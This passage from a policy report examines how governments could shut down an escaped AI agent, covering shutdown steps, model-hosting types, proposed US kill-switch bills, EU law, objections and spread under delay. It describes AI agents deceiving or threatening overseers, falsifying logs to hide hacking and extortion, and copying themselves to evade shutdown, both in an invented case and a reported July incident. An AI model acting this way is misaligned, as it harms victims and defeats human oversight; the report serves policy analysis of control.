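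4. **Shutting down the facility.** The data centre's operator may be unwilling or unreachable, or the agent may have compromised its systems. A court order could overcome a refusal but would take time.
5. **Compelled network disconnection.** Officials would need to reach many internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators, and one missed connection could leave the agent online. The legal powers are untested, poorly suited to the task, or both.
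6. **Cutting grid power.** Utilities, grid operators and the government would all have a part in this. Backup generators could keep the facility running, and the agent might also have access to computers abroad.

The early steps can fail because a company fears losing money or being sued, or because people cannot agree quickly enough that an agent is out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could cause such failures deliberately, by deceiving or threatening the people in charge.

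They illustrate the problem with an invented case. A medium-sized firm licenses a copy of an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. It hides this from the firm by sending false logs. The model's developer cannot switch the agent off, because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted copy or the machines running it.

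If the companies involved would not act, officials would probably have to go to court. An order might come quickly, since American judges have approved operations against botnets within about a day. But nobody contested those applications, and a data centre operator with paying customers might well contest an application to shut down an agent. Officials would also have to find the building where the agent was running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the agent could be in many places smaller and less conspicuous than the site where its developer trained it.

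Cutting off the electricity would not be quicker. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do so both swiftly and lawfully. The federal government's emergency power over the grid serves a different purpose. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, explains that section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants and transmission lines during a war or an emergency. In summer 2026 the department also issued orders that let two grid operators make data centres switch to their own backup generators, though by July neither operator had needed to, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Such an order relieves the grid but leaves the computers running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and continued on backup power.

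The lack of a fast legal route matters most in moderately serious cases like the invented one. The paper acknowledges that officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe. Better law would also achieve little against an agent that could move to new machines faster than officials could find it, and the paper's analysis excludes such agents.

In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from the technical side. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. Blocking one misused account is simple, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, with more people to coordinate them.

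New tools could make some of the steps faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets a company halt one of its own agents by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The company says this works even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product would do little against an agent running on a stranger's machine. The article also describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. Such chips could eventually help stop agents whose owners refuse to cooperate, but the many chips already in use have no such mechanism.

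### Hosted models, licensed copies and open weights

How easily anyone could stop a spreading agent depends largely on who holds the weights of the model behind it.

**Hosted models.** An agent's software may spread to thousands of computers while every copy still relies on one model on the developer's servers. The developer can then disable all the copies by blocking their accounts or, if it cannot tell them apart from ordinary customers, by switching off the model for everyone. One order to the developer would be enough, unless the agent could switch to another model. The main difficulty is noticing the problem, as it was for OpenAI in July.

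**Licensed copies.** Some customers run a developer's closed model on their own or rented machines. The developer knows who they are, so officials could draw up a list of places to search. But each customer would have to cooperate or receive an order, and the developer may have no technical way to switch off the copies. The invented case involves licensed copies.

**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download the weights of these models, and nobody has a list of who has done so. A government could order websites to stop offering the files and data centres to stop running them, but copies already downloaded would remain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. For the second type, he recommends investing in resilience now so that an AI system has fewer targets to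 attack. The same advice seems sensible for open-weight agents, since a shutdown order could remove only some of the copies.

An order against an open-weight model would also affect people defending against attacks. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

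### Proposals for a shutdown power

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would let a cabinet secretary order a company to suspend an AI model. Members introduced both on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The table compares them with a draft law from Anthropic and with the EU's AI Act, which is already in force.

| | Who decides | Threshold | When an order takes effect | Court review | Status in December 2026 |
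|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A serious incident has occurred | The company must act as soon as practicable | Appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | When the developer receives it | Mostly after a final order | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | After the court agrees | Before the order | Draft, under revision |
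| EU AI Act | European Commission | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | No fixed emergency deadline | EU courts can review fines | In force |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran (H.R. 9917), would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to stop their models, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Homeland Security Secretary could order companies to use those means. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

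An order requires a "covered incident". This could be an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It could also be a loss-of-control scenario, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that covers many ordinary malfunctions. The main restraint is that the Secretary's response must be proportionate.

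A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

Rep. Ted Lieu argued in a CNBC interview that Congress should act quickly because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Yet the bill might not have covered the July attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and OpenAI's agents were being tested. Government lawyers could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet. The bill also applies to companies that make a covered system available to others, but the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says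 it never intended to release.

The bill would probably not cover the firm in the Brown University paper's hypothetical case either, because it applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology. The Secretary could change these definitions by regulation, but not during an emergency unless the process were very fast.

The proposed **FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) also has sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees the day it was introduced. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk would have to come from certain causes, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

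The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Normally the developer would first have a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too imminent. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the department would have to rule within 30 days of the request. Courts could not review the order until the Secretary made it final, except on constitutional claims. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, anyone who deliberately violated an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years.

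The controls on Fable and its sister model lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order of that length could begin and end without ordinary court review. But the Secretary would have had to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The government never gave Anthropic's customers or the public that information in June.

This bill deals better with licensed copies. Unless an order stated otherwise, it would cover any modified version of the suspended model and bind anyone who knew of the order and helped the developer continue the forbidden use. Such an order might reach the firm in the invented case, once officials had found it.

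The FRONTIER Act would also be the only law under which federal officials could restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would be harder to repeat the June export order on those grounds. But if Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, one law might give the Homeland Security Secretary a power to order shutdowns that the other took away. Hawaii's response to coqui frogs suffered from similar confusion over which agency could act.

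**Anthropic's draft.** In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a provision that would override some state laws. Requiring a hearing before a shutdown would protect developers from mistaken orders better than either House bill does, but a dangerous agent could keep running until the judge ruled.

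Supporters of a British shutdown power proposed an amendment that would have allowed challenges in the High Court. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the government rejected calls for a kill switch. Its headline refers to the main weakness of a purely national power, which is that the most advanced systems are in the United States.

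The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models took effect in August 2026, and it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. These rules come from product safety law and suit a company that sells a faulty model in Europe, but a recall notice to the provider would not remove an agent from machines the provider does not control.

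Feldgoise and colleagues list further proposals, including a Senate bill and an 18 September executive order by California's governor, meant to advance an AI kill switch. Neither House bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Colgan and colleagues object that proposals like these focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this objection by requiring companies to maintain a working off switch for their own models. But both bills depend mainly on orders to AI companies, so they would help least when an agent is running on a machine whose owner is unknown or unwilling to cooperate.

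### Fears of abuse and new security holes

Some critics think a compulsory off switch would be dangerous. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that such a switch would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s, was an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. In 1994 a researcher found a flaw in it, and the government later abandoned the project.

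The comparison is only partly fair, because the government would have kept the keys to the Clipper Chip, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act leaves the switch with the company and lets the Secretary order its use. Developers of hosted models can already cut off every user, so the bill would add little risk for those models. The risk would be greater if Congress required a remote switch in licensed copies of models or in the chips that run them, because an attacker who gained control of the switch could turn off AI systems in hospitals or power companies.

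The headline claim of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is hard to support for a switch that only a developer can operate. Still, a sudden shutdown could do serious harm if essential services relied on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider that risk when writing the rules, and suggests moving such services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

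Other critics worry more about political misuse. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it is unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Rozenshtein's criticism of the June order, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), implies that the country already has a kill switch that a statute could limit.

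The AI Kill Switch Act sets a broad threshold for an order and gives the order no expiry date, so an administration with a grudge against a company could misuse it. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower threshold, time limits and a duty to lift the order once the danger has passed, but it keeps most disputes out of court for up to 45 days. Either act would work only if someone recognised in real time that a model had crossed the threshold, as TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off* notes. In July, OpenAI's own staff took more than a week to do that.

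### Who would object to a shutdown

Public opinion might favour a shutdown, at least at first. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half thought development should pause. People and organisations with something specific to lose are more likely to object.

A company that relies on a hosted model can quickly lose its business if officials order the model shut down. Legion LegalTech sued the US government 11 days after the Fable order. If a spreading agent used the same model as millions of honest customers, many of them might sue too, or press officials to block only the suspicious accounts. That request would be reasonable if the developer could reliably identify those accounts.

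**Deployers.** The firm that deployed the agent would lose income from a shutdown and might be liable for damage, so it would have a strong reason to deny that the agent was out of control. The firm might also sincerely believe its denial. In the invented case, the agent has falsified the firm's records so that they show nothing wrong.

Cutting a data centre's power or network to stop an agent could harm hundreds of tenants who have nothing to do with it. People whose private computers hold a copy of the agent could object to investigators accessing those computers, as civil-liberties groups did over botnets.

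An American order has no direct force over a server in another country. The government there might prefer to investigate for itself, distrust the evidence or object to American officials deleting files from servers on its territory. Police from several countries cooperated against the Emotet botnet, but no government wanted to keep it. A country whose companies used the AI agent's underlying model might be less willing to cooperate.

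**The US government.** Officials may also defend an AI system against people who want to cut its power. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI for running gas turbines in Mississippi without the required air pollution permits, and asked a court to shut them down. The turbines power a data centre for xAI's chatbot, Grok. In June the Justice Department moved to join the case and have it dismissed (Coleman, 2026). According to MLex's *US DOJ says shutting down xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026), the department argued that the suit threatened national security because it could cut off power for AI that supports military operations. The government could make the same argument if a runaway agent used a system the armed forces relied on, though this dispute does not involve such an agent.

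Advocates of AI welfare think AI systems may have interests that deserve moral consideration. They might oppose deleting an agent, much as animal-rights groups opposed killing grey squirrels in Italy. Keeping a copy of the weights should meet part of their concern, because the shutdown could then be reversed. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights, probably as evidence.

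Several American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Courts there are therefore very unlikely to let an agent sue in its own name, but people could still sue to block a shutdown. Groups went to court to protect rats on Anacapa and goats on San Clemente, though neither animal is a legal person. In federal court, advocates would usually have to show that the shutdown harms them personally, which might be easier for a user strongly attached to a model than for a campaign group. They could also rely on an unrelated legal fault, as the Anacapa plaintiffs did with the missing bird permit.

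### What a delay could cost

A dispute as long as the one over Fable could do far more harm if an agent stayed active throughout. The table uses the doubling formula applied earlier to feral animals, with two invented doubling times.

| Delay | Doubling every week | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day, about the time judges took to approve botnet operations | 1.1-fold | 2-fold |
| 11.5 days, from the July agents' first internet access to OpenAI's alert | 3.1-fold | About 2,900-fold |
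| 19 days, the length of the Fable suspension | 6.6-fold | About 520,000-fold |

Both growth rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured one for AI agents in the wild. Hetzscholdt (2026) writes in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* that no frontier model could yet complete the whole process of copying itself and surviving without help, but Colgan and colleagues believe some agents can already move quickly to almost any device.

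At the slower rate, ten copies would become about 66 during a 19-day dispute, which would make the clean-up harder but perhaps still manageable. At the faster rate, they would become more than five million if there were enough suitable machines. There probably would not be enough, because an advanced model needs much more powerful hardware than a computer worm does, so growth would slow well before that point.

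How far an agent spreads also depends on whether it keeps running during the legal dispute. Under both House bills, an order would stay in force during the company's appeal, so copies under the company's control could not multiply during a 19-day appeal. Under Anthropic's draft, the agent could spread until the court ruled. If the judge took a day, as in the botnet cases, the population would at most double at these rates. A contested hearing that lasted weeks could allow far more spread.

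The number of copies matters much less if they all depend on one hosted model, because the developer can disable a million of them as quickly as ten. If the copies run on licensed or open-weight models, investigators would have to find each machine, so their work would grow with the number of copies.
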